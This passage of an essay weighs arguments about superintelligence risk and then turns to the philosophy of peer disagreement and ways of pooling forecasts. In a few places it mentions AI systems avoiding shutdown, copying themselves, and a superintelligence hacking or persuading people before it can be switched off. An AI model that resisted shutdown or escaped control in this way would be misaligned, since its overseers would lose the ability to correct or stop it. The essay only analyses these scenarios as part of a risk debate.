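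Cegłowski also takes the inside view, with mixed results. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine without a body might not be able to get people to do what it wants. But people, unlike cats, understand arguments and accept money. He also says we can't even build a secure webcam, so we are unlikely to be able to program lasting good values into a machine that keeps rewriting itself, but that is a reason to worry more about superintelligence. His complaint that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" was stronger in 2016, and he limited it to the technology of the time. Organisations such as METR now test whether AI models can copy themselves or avoid shutdown, although nobody can run such tests on a superintelligence before one exists.

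In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport tries to explain the belief by describing how it spread. In the early 2000s, groups devoted to highly rational thinking began to argue that preventing a rare catastrophe could be worth a lot of money. Rogue AI became one of their main subjects, and for years they asked what would happen *if* such a machine existed. By Newport's account, after ChatGPT appeared, many of them began to ask what would happen *when* it did, without ever explaining how anybody would build it. He imagines a speaker lecturing a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would ask how anyone was going to clone one, and would laugh the speaker out of the room if there was no good answer.

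This kind of laughter is reasonable because people would stop laughing if they got an answer. One reader replied to Newport that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions to clone a Tyrannosaurus, and some founders of the field warned that success could wipe out humanity, the conference should certainly discuss fences. Newport also wrote that nobody had any idea how to make AI powerful enough to build cutting-edge computer systems on its own. That is still true of the whole job but much less true of its parts, judging by Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic.

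Even if Newport's history is entirely right, it can only remove evidence for superintelligence. If people believe in superintelligence because their friends do, their belief isn't evidence for or against it. Newport's history also leaves out people who reached the idea earlier by other routes, including Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

### Where the reaction misleads

Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans and refuses to think about it further. He is wrong to do this, but the same habit, called the absurdity heuristic, protects other people from nonsense. The essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on three situations in which the heuristic fails.

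Sometimes people know the underlying laws and should rely on them instead of on familiar patterns. Nearly everything falls when someone lets go of it, but anybody who can calculate buoyancy knows that a helium balloon will rise. Sometimes good abstract evidence, such as a set of careful studies, contradicts a familiar rule of thumb. And sometimes the familiar pattern stops holding before the forecast period ends. Yudkowsky thinks the world fifty years ahead usually looks absurd, because everyday life changes so much in that time even though physical laws stay the same.

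Superintelligence fits the last description best. It breaks no known physical law, but it seems absurd because nothing like it has ever happened. That is a real reason to doubt that it will arrive within the next year, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive within fifty.

A famous example of mistaken ridicule comes from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone hoping to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons to split others. Stuart Russell, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, points out that Szilard had the idea less than 24 hours after the speech.

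Rutherford had reasons to dismiss atomic power. The experiments of his day used far more energy than they released, and Szilard didn't yet know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942. Rutherford's mistake was to conclude that no method would work because no known method did. It would be the same mistake to conclude that superintelligence is impossible because language models cannot reach it, since researchers may find other methods.

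Szilard's story also weakens the complaint about fiction. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard read the year before his walk. Fiction can suggest a real possibility, but it can also make one seem more likely than it is, because vivid details are persuasive even though each added detail makes the whole less probable. Nick Bostrom's scenario of tiny factories releasing mosquito-like missiles all over the world, which Cegłowski quotes, is less probable than the general claim that a superintelligence could be dangerous. Showing that the missiles are ridiculous therefore doesn't refute the general claim.

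Stories about mocked ideas that came true prove very little, because people choose them for their endings. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for the "absurd" claim that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers managed it in 1915. But in 1934, less than a year after Szilard's walk, Nikola Tesla announced a beam that he said could destroy 10,000 aircraft from 250 miles away. Nobody ever built it, and few writers on ridicule mention it. The astronomer Carl Sagan noted that people laughed at Bozo the Clown as well as the Wright brothers. A fair test would take every bold forecast from a given year, record which ones people mocked at the time, and count how many of each group came true.

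Yudkowsky goes further and claims that calling forecasts absurd has done worse over the past few centuries than saying "I don't know". This is probably too strong. Suppose "absurd" means a credence of 1% and "I don't know" means 50%. By the Brier score, "absurd" does worse only if more than about a quarter of the dismissed forecasts come true. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, lowers the threshold to about 15%, or to about 5% if "absurd" means one in a million. It seems unlikely that a quarter of the dismissed forecasts came true, though 5% is easier to believe. Calling forecasts absurd is therefore much safer if the word means "I'd bet heavily against it" than if it means "it can't happen".

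### How far ridicule should move a credence

Ridicule is evidence only if people ridicule false ideas more often than true ones. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in a radical forecast and then learns that most people laugh at it. Suppose also that people ridicule 90% of the radical forecasts that turn out true and 99% of those that turn out false. By Bayes' rule the new credence is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{ridiculed}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.09}{0.981} \approx 9.2\%$$

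The credence barely moves because people who laugh at nearly every strange idea provide little evidence when they laugh at another. The figures are invented, and the result depends on the gap between them, so the next table shows the results for other figures. Each row starts from a credence of 10%.

| Who is laughing | True forecasts they ridicule | False forecasts they ridicule | New credence |
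|---|---|---|---|
| People who laugh at almost anything strange | 90% | 99% | 9.2% |
| People who recognise half of the true forecasts | 50% | 99% | 5.3% |
| Specialists who have studied the claim | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Specialists who can usually find the error | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |

Ridicule therefore counts for more when the people laughing have examined the idea and have often taken other strange ideas seriously. A physicist's ridicule of a perpetual-motion machine belongs in the last row, because a physicist can say which law the machine would break. Rutherford had no such law to cite, so his dismissal does not belong there, although it seemed to.

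The number of people laughing at an idea matters only if they judged it independently. Ten independent people from the first row would lower the credence from 10% to about 4%, but if all ten were repeating one person's joke, it would fall only to 9.2%.

Most radical forecasts fail, which is a good reason to start with a probability of 10% instead of 50%. Someone who then lowers the figure again because the forecast sounds radical is counting the same evidence twice.

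The same arithmetic supports Cegłowski's warning about clever arguments. If a skilled speaker can convince a listener of 99% of true radical forecasts and 90% of false ones, a listener who starts with 10% credence in a forecast should raise it only to 10.9% after being convinced. A gullible person therefore learns little from being convinced, just as a habitual mocker learns little from laughing. Both would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their reaction to the idea.

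Under the assumptions in the first row, the *absence* of ridicule would be much stronger evidence than ridicule. People fail to laugh at 10% of true forecasts and only 1% of false ones, so a radical forecast that nobody laughed at would deserve a credence of about 53%. Whether the growing respectability of superintelligence is strong evidence that it is coming depends on why people stopped laughing.

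### How the grounds for dismissal moved

When Scott Alexander became interested in AI risk around 2007, the usual response was that nobody believed in it except internet crackpots. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, the response became that a few outsiders might believe in it, but real AI researchers did not. A *Popular Science* article was headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better".

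In 2015 Alexander answered with a list of prominent researchers who had taken the idea seriously. They included Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, and Turing, who had written that "at some stage" we should expect machines to take control. Because Alexander chose the names to make his point, the list refutes the claim that no serious researcher was concerned but doesn't show how many were. Large surveys have since found that many less famous researchers share the concern.

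Raising the standard from celebrities to researchers was reasonable, since a researcher's opinion is better evidence than a billionaire's. Different people may also have made the two objections. But anyone who had dismissed the danger *because* no researcher believed in it needed to become more concerned after 2015 or find another reason to dismiss it.

By 2023 the common reasons for dismissing the idea were different. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In response, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and wanted people to concentrate on the harm AI was already doing. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive", though a warning can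 be unconstructive and still be correct. Price and Connelly replied that Nature had not assembled the expertise needed to rule the danger out, and that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Someone who saw only the name might conclude that both governments now expected superintelligence.

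They would be wrong, because the dialogue is about AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Four days after the White House announcement, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, which is broad enough to include software that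 suggests films.

Trump had also made clear that he was adopting the term "super intelligence" without endorsing the warnings. According to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, he told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and in the same speech he compared predictions of AI doom to the "hoax" of climate change.

Official attention would be weak evidence even if the dialogue were about superintelligence. Governments respond to voters, rivals, companies and recent incidents, and they would probably want a channel for AI incidents even if machines were never going to surpass people. They also sometimes take false ideas seriously. American military and intelligence agencies, for example, funded research into psychic spying for about twenty years, until 1995. Support from people who changed their minds after studying the subject,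 as Hinton did, is better evidence, but their reasons still matter more than their fame.

The range of respectable opinion has changed a lot. In 2015 Alexander agreed with sceptics that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot, and he thought that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in December 2026 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Old dismissals also remain popular. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk to new readers in June, nearly ten years after he gave it.

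### The distraction argument and its companions

Nature's editorial gave two reasons for its complaint. The first was that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both reasons concern the effects of *talking* about superintelligence. They can help us judge whether worrying about it is worth those effects, but they can't show that superintelligence is improbable.

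In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the argument into premises and tested each one. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives were already prominent in policy debates, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products. Politicians were also still addressing present harms. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose.

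They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. A regulator who spends a year on rules for future systems can't spend that year on biased hiring software. Their evidence shows that present harms still got attention, but they can't tell from it how much more those harms would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so it helps that most of their examples are public facts that anybody can check.

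Events in 2026 fit Nature's first reason only partly. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House and Beijing announced their dialogue after weeks of growing calls for *stricter* regulation, so alarm about AI had not stopped people from arguing for rules. Competition between nations did intensify, but Trump promoted the race with China while dismissing the warnings. Talk of doom may encourage such a race, but the race can evidently happen without it.

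A related argument accuses the people giving the warnings of insincerity. After hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that industry leaders who believed present systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should shut down their data centres at once. Keeping the data centres running suggests that these leaders don't think disaster is certain and imminent, but they might still see a 10% chance of it in a few decades, or expect less careful rivals to continue without them. Even if they are insincere, their warning may still be correct.

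Swoboda and colleagues examine two further arguments that superintelligence needs little special attention, even though AI could be dangerous. According to the "argument from human frailty," AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. People already have good reasons to correct those failings, so proponents see little need to study takeovers by machines. But it is hard to know which failings matter. If every mistake in building a machine counts as human frailty, the argument amounts only to advice to avoid mistakes, and finding out which mistakes could be fatal may require studying the same takeover scenarios.

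The "checkpoints" argument is that people will have many opportunities to stop. They can decline to build a superintelligence, refuse it access to weapons, keep control of its electricity and chips, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest version: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning about existential risk, mainly from misuse.

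Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, because a superintelligence could hack, persuade and copy itself before anybody could switch it off. They partly assume what they need to prove. A machine that greatly exceeded people in cognitive work might still fail at some practical tasks, and one that depended on human technicians for its power supply would be vulnerable. Their objection to the earliest checkpoint is better. People can decline to build a dangerous machine only if they recognise it in advance and their rivals also hold back. New abilities in AI models have often surprised their developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Pinker's advice could still work, but people would first have to take the idea seriously enough to decide which machines not to build.

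## How much other people's disagreement should change your own confidence

Disagreement from careful, well-informed people who have studied a claim is harder to dismiss than ridicule from people who haven't. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant ended up giving a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%. A reader who finds one group's arguments better still has to decide how much weight to give the other group's opinion.

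Philosophers usually begin with a simpler dispute between epistemic peers, who have roughly equal evidence and ability to assess it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither has drunk more wine than the other or feels surer than usual. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely.

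Being very sure beforehand does not change this. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and the ticket's number is the sum of three figures printed on it. You add them up, find that the total isn't the winning number, and are 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says she has won. Suppose each of you gets 1 sum in 100 wrong, and a wrong total is equally likely to match any ticket. If she has won, she had a 1 in a million win and you made a 1 in 100 mistake. If she has lost, she made a 1 in 100 mistake, and her wrong total had a 1 in a million chance of matching the winning number. These explanations are about equally likely, so your credence that she has won should rise from 1 in a million to about 50%.

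If the friend at the restaurant says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, the others can ignore her. Christensen explains that they have checked their answer against common sense, which is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't. He generalizes that people should judge who is more likely to have made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A sceptic about AI risk therefore can't use the concerned group's 20% estimate as evidence that they reason poorly, but can point out that most of them came through one foundation's contacts, since that is true whatever the risk is.

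### Equal weight

Conciliationism is the view that learning that a peer disagrees with you should move you towards the peer's opinion. Elga (2006) defends a demanding version, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. On this view, a peer's conclusion counts exactly as much as your own.

Elga's main argument uses a horse race. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a close finish. One sees Horse A win, and the other sees Horse B. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right. After 100 such disagreements, without ever learning the results, she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, because she has only compared her friend's answers with her own and marked most of them wrong.

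More exactly, Elga thinks that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you thought you were, before thinking the question through, to be right in a disagreement of this kind. If you already knew that your friend thinks badly in hot weather and is wrong in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you may be 80% confident that you are right when you disagree on a hot day. The rule therefore also covers advisers who are better or worse judges than you.

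The equal weight view seems to leave little room for convictions. On most difficult political questions, a thoughtful person knows equally thoughtful people on every side, and giving them all equal weight would apparently mean suspending judgement. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. Another objection is that your own careful thinking would count for only one part in a hundred once 99 peers had given their opinions. Elga accepts this, because if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you are independently got a different answer, you should believe them.

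### Does the original evidence still count?

On a steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion unchanged when a peer disagrees. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended one such view in 2005, which Elga calls the "right-reasons view". On this view, if one peer has assessed the evidence correctly and the other has not, the first may keep their opinion and the second should revise theirs.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly objects that equal weight makes the evidence itself irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One peer has a credence of 0.2 and the other, who has misread the evidence, has 0.8. Under equal weight, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supported. In another example, the evidence supports 0.3, but both peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. When they learn of each other's credences they settle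 on 0.8, which is reasonable on the equal weight view. Kelly thinks two people can't make a baseless opinion reasonable just by discovering that they share it.

By 2010, Kelly no longer thought that reading the evidence correctly entitles anyone to ignore a peer who disagrees. He imagines a mathematician who finds a genuine proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to colleagues one at a time, each of whom studies it carefully and independently declares it unsound. She should become less confident even though her proof is correct, because people sometimes feel certain of faulty proofs. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's verdict should lower it a little.

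Kelly's "total evidence view" therefore counts both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it. A proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts. But when a very large number of independent peers disagree with you, their disagreement can outweigh almost any argument, and Kelly's advice becomes practically the same as Elga's.

Kelly's view is hard to apply because misreading the evidence feels the same as reading it correctly, so neither person can tell which of them the view favours. Kelly answers that peers, unlike two thermometers with different readings, can examine their reasoning and look for the fault. This is a good answer for mathematics, where a program can now check a proof line by line, but it helps less with AI risk. The participants in the collaboration examined each other's reasoning for eight weeks, and neither group found a fault that the other would admit.

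### Can the same evidence support two answers?

The "uniqueness thesis" holds that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in any claim, and "permissivism" denies this. If permissivism is true, two peers might reach different credences from the same evidence and both be fully rational.

Christensen doubts that people who disagree can ignore each other, even if the evidence supports their different credences equally well. He imagines two doctors with a gravely ill patient and two theories of the illness. One theory is simpler and the other fits the data slightly better. One doctor gives the simpler theory 65% because she cares more about simplicity, and her colleague gives it 35%. The treatment for the simpler theory is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't reasonably admit that her colleague's credence has just as much support as her own and then order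 the painful treatment anyway. In his view, she should either think her colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move her own credence towards her colleague's.

Kelly replies that uniqueness is an extreme claim. In Bayesian terms, it means there is a single correct set of starting credences and even the slightest departure is irrational. Even Bayesians who are unusually strict about starting credences mostly reject that. If one person has a credence of 0.7 and another has a slightly lower one, Kelly sees no reason why both can't be reasonable, or why either should change their credence.

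Kelly's argument is persuasive for small differences, but the estimates of the groups in the collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. Like the two doctors, the groups gave different weights to considerations that both recognised. If the evidence permits anything from 0.12% to 20%, it barely constrains the answer, and each side's estimate mainly reflects its starting view. Each side therefore has little reason to act on its own estimate alone.

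### A rule that applies to itself

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism too. Suppose a conciliationist is 80% confident in the view and meets an equally able philosopher who is only 20% confident in it. She should drop to 50% by her own rule, and then she has no more reason to follow the rule than to reject it.

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that this refutes any view that tells people to give ground on every subject. He adopts a "partly conciliatory" view instead, which recommends giving ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. He defends this exception, which looks like special pleading, by arguing that any basic method of forming beliefs has to endorse itself. For example, a consumer magazine that recommended both a toaster and a rival magazine would contradict itself if the rival recommended a different toaster.

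Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, renews the charge that conciliationism defeats itself. *More hope for conciliationism* concludes that the view probably follows if evidence of our own fallibility should affect our beliefs at all, but leaves open whether it should. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that other philosophers' dissent has made him significantly less confident in conciliationism, though he suspects he is still a bit more confident than it allows.

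The charge is a serious problem for a theory meant to cover every disagreement, but it gives the diner little reason to keep insisting on $43. The reason to doubt her arithmetic was her friend's equally good record, which doesn't depend on what philosophers conclude about disagreement.

### Why perfect reasoners would agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners cannot "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. If two people start with the same credences, update them by Bayes' rule on whatever each learns, and have common knowledge of each other's current credence in a claim, then those two credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

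A small game shows how this happens. Someone rolls a four-sided die out of sight, and Nora and Sam want to know whether it shows a 1 or a 4, rather than a 2 or a 3. A referee tells Nora only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Sam only whether it is a 4. Both know these rules. The die shows a 1.

1. Nora knows that the number is 1 or 2, so she announces 50%. Sam learns nothing, because she would also have announced 50% for a high number.
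2. Sam knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so he announces 33%. Nora can now tell that it isn't a 4.
3. Nora announces 50% again. If the referee had told her "high", she would now know that the number was 3 and would announce 0%. Sam can therefore tell that it is 1 or 2.
4. Sam announces 50%, and they agree.

Sam worked out what Nora must know from the fact that her answer stayed the same, so he adopted it. Splitting the difference between the first two announcements would have given 42%, which neither player's information supported.

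Real disputants don't meet Aumann's conditions. The two groups in the collaboration began from different comparisons, so they probably had different starting credences. People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they can't be sure that an opponent follows it or is honest. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have shown that some of the conditions can be relaxed, so a lasting disagreement between people with the same starting credences suggests that at least one of them is making a mistake. But the theorem doesn't show which one, and it doesn't apply if their starting credences differ.

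### Better judges and copied opinions

Most advisers are not exact peers. Some are better judges, like the weather forecaster in Elga's example. If she gives a 60% chance of rain, most people should adopt that number. But if she gives a 5% chance without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should adopt the credence she *would* have if you told her. Similarly, an engineer who has seen an unreleased AI model should ask what an outsider would forecast after seeing it too, rather than adopt the outsider's current forecast.

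A person can also judge some parts of a question better than other people do, and other parts worse. Domain experts have a better record on the pace of AI progress, so their views on timing deserve extra weight. That record justifies much less extra weight for their views on whether people could control a superintelligence.

Opinions that people took from one another should count for less. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost everyone of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly notes that students who follow their teacher may well be more reliable than if they had judged for themselves, but, as with Goldman's follower, their agreement is not extra evidence.

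Statistics gives a way to measure the loss. Suppose *n* people make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the eleven concerned participants in the collaboration would be worth about 1.8 independent people, and so would the eleven sceptics. With a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey would be worth about ten. Nobody has measured the true correlations, but 0.1 is plausible for people in one field, and if it is right, surveying more of them would add very little. Kelly notes that opinions can be correlated even when nobody copies anyone else. If two people would always respond to evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one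 piece of evidence even if they have never met.

### When peerhood is itself in dispute

Elga answers the worry about convictions with an example about abortion. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics. Ann considers Beth intelligent, honest and well informed. But they have discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of it. Even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she will expect Beth to be wrong about that too. So she doesn't consider Beth a peer on this question, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's position.

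One objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the related questions. Perhaps she should treat the whole cluster as one large disagreement and give Beth's view of it equal weight. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her moral outlook, she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is, so the equal weight view implies nothing about what she should do. This describes deep disagreements well, but it is uncomfortable advice, because people who follow it end up deferring mostly to those who already agree with them. Two closed groups could both follow Elga's rule and never change their views.

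The dispute over AI risk is partly like Ann and Beth's, because the two groups disagree about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, which affects nearly everything else. But they also agree on a lot, since both expected powerful AI by 2100 and gave roughly similar estimates of the risk of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years. They also answered many of the same short-range questions, so each can check the other's competence without first settling who is right about extinction. Elga says that equal weight still requires people who share much of their outlook to give each other's opinions significant weight, so it would be hard for either group to justify giving the other none.

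### Combining 20% and 0.12%

People who give two opinions equal weight still need a way to decide what number to adopt. They need a pooling rule, which combines several probabilities into one. Elga denies that his equal-weight view generally means averaging credences.

The simplest rule is the ordinary average, or linear pool. For 20% and 0.12% it gives

$$\frac{20\% + 0.12\%}{2} \approx 10\%$$

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

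$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0012} \approx 0.017$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

The rules define "halfway" differently. The average is halfway in percentage points, so the concerned person's figure falls by half while the sceptic's rises more than eightyfold. The geometric mean is halfway in ratios, so the concerned person's odds fall by a factor of about 14 and the sceptic's rise by the same factor. The choice of rule matters little when the two probabilities are 40% and 60%, but a great deal when one of them is tiny.

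The argument for the linear pool is that it follows from ordinary probability theory if you think one of the two people has the right credence and you don't know which. If there is a chance *w* that 20% is right, and otherwise 0.12% is right, your own credence has to be

$$p = w \times 20\% + (1-w) \times 0.12\%$$

The argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same answer whether people average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both people see evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their credences rise to about 71% and 1.2%, which average to 36%. If they had averaged first and then updated the 10%, they would have reached 53%. With the geometric mean they get 15% in either order. Defenders of the linear pool can reply that the evidence should also change the weight *w*, because the concerned person had thought such evidence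 much more likely than the sceptic did and so becomes more credible when it appears. Adjusting *w* accordingly raises the 36% to 53%.

Each rule also has a weakness. The linear pool is almost unaffected by how low the lower estimate is. If the sceptic's credence were one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the average would still be 10%. The geometric mean would fall to about 0.0016%, so one person's recklessly low estimate can greatly reduce the combined figure, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

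Neither rule fits people who have *different* evidence. If it rains on half of all days and two forecasters with unrelated evidence each say 80%, the chance of rain is about 94%, but any average of their forecasts would be 80%. This matters little for the collaboration, because both groups had read much the same arguments.

The pooled credence depends on both the pooling rule and the weight given to each group. The table shows the result for someone who leans towards the sceptics but gives the concerned group some weight.

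| Weight on the 20% group | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.22% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |

A very low credence is hard to maintain under the linear pool. Even if the sceptics' own figure were zero, the pooled credence would be 20% of *w*, which exceeds 0.1% once *w* exceeds 0.5%. So anyone who pools linearly and wants to stay below 0.1% must be more than 99.5% sure that the concerned group is wrong. Few people have a record that would justify such certainty about a dispute between well-informed groups.

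If anyone who made an alarming claim automatically received a weight of 0.5%, the same arithmetic would work for absurd claims too. A stranger who says there is a 20% chance that the Moon will explode deserves far less weight than that. The concerned group's weight has to come from its members' knowledge of AI and their forecasting records, not from how high a probability they give.

The linear pool seems the better choice for this dispute. The groups disagreed about which way of thinking about the future is reliable, rather than making slightly different measurements of the same thing, and the linear pool represents uncertainty about which way of thinking is right. But someone who gives the groups equal weight ends up above 1% under either rule.

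### How modest to be

How much weight people should give to others' disagreement depends in practice on how far they should trust their own reading of the arguments. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a person's own reading should count no more than any one peer's, and much less than an expert's.

His central case concerns a tree. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. Oliver, who knows nothing except these facts, should say 60%, and over thousands of trees he would do better that way than by always siding with one of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same. If Adam moves back towards 80% because he finds the leaf shapes convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80% already includes them. (Kelly would answer that Adam can see the leaves and Oliver can't.)

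Averaging more people's guesses helps further. If their errors are independent and don't all lean the same way, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the typical error of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Where experts exist, Lewis compares the amateur to someone with a sundial standing next to an atomic clock, who learns practically nothing more from the sundial after reading the clock.

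Lewis answers the objection that experts are often wrong by asking, "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, but so do people who read economics in their spare time, and the economists still know more. A student who has just learned a seemingly decisive argument against the minimum wage should notice that economists also know it and remain divided. Someone with a new argument can publish it and see whether it changes experts' minds.

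In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody applies such modesty consistently. If everyone's opinion counted equally, an atheist would have to adopt something like humanity's average confidence that God exists, which Yudkowsky supposes might be 80%. An atheist who counted only scientists' opinions would be trusting his own judgement about who the experts are, and a believer could choose priests in the same way. Yudkowsky also imagines a superintelligence reasoning modestly. Nearly everyone who has believed themselves vastly more intelligent than other people has been deluded, so it would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, despite its detailed memories of engineers building it.

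Yudkowsky advises using all the evidence, including evidence about one's own reliability, and correcting one's estimate of each person as results come in. He once spent about two months helping to write a lesson on sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and afterwards he became much more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Moving towards Salamon's view would have helped, but deferring to reputation would have given the wrong answer, because an outsider would have judged Yudkowsky the more experienced teacher.

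Yudkowsky is right that modesty can't remove personal judgement, because someone has to decide who the experts are. Lewis's own view is less crude than a vote of all humanity, since it weights people by their ability. They disagree mainly about how much to trust your own assessment of your ability, and Yudkowsky's method depends on seeing results. He could discover that Salamon was right because the lesson failed in front of him. People can also check their forecasts of AI progress against results and learn whether their judgement deserves extra weight, but they can't do this with forecasts of human extinction, which makes Lewis's question much harder to answer there. Yudkowsky also has a stake in rejecting modesty, because accepting it would mean moderating his institute's warnings about AI considerably.

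### Two numbers instead of one

Much of the argument about modesty becomes easier if people separate two credences. One comes from your own reading of the arguments, and the other is your credence all things considered, after allowing for what other people think. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of a person who says that the probability is 0.8 by her own lights but that her actual credence is 0.6. A sceptic about AI risk might likewise say "0.12% on my reading of the arguments, and 2% all things considered". This sceptic can argue just as firmly as before that the concerned group is mistaken, while admitting a fair chance of being wrong.

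Other people need to know the credence you held before adjusting for disagreement so that they can do their own pooling. Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic, whose credences differ by a factor of about 170, average them and each report only the result, 10%. A newcomer who hears both reports would wrongly conclude that the experts agree. The newcomer also can't tell how much of each 10% came from the other person, and may count the same opinion several times.

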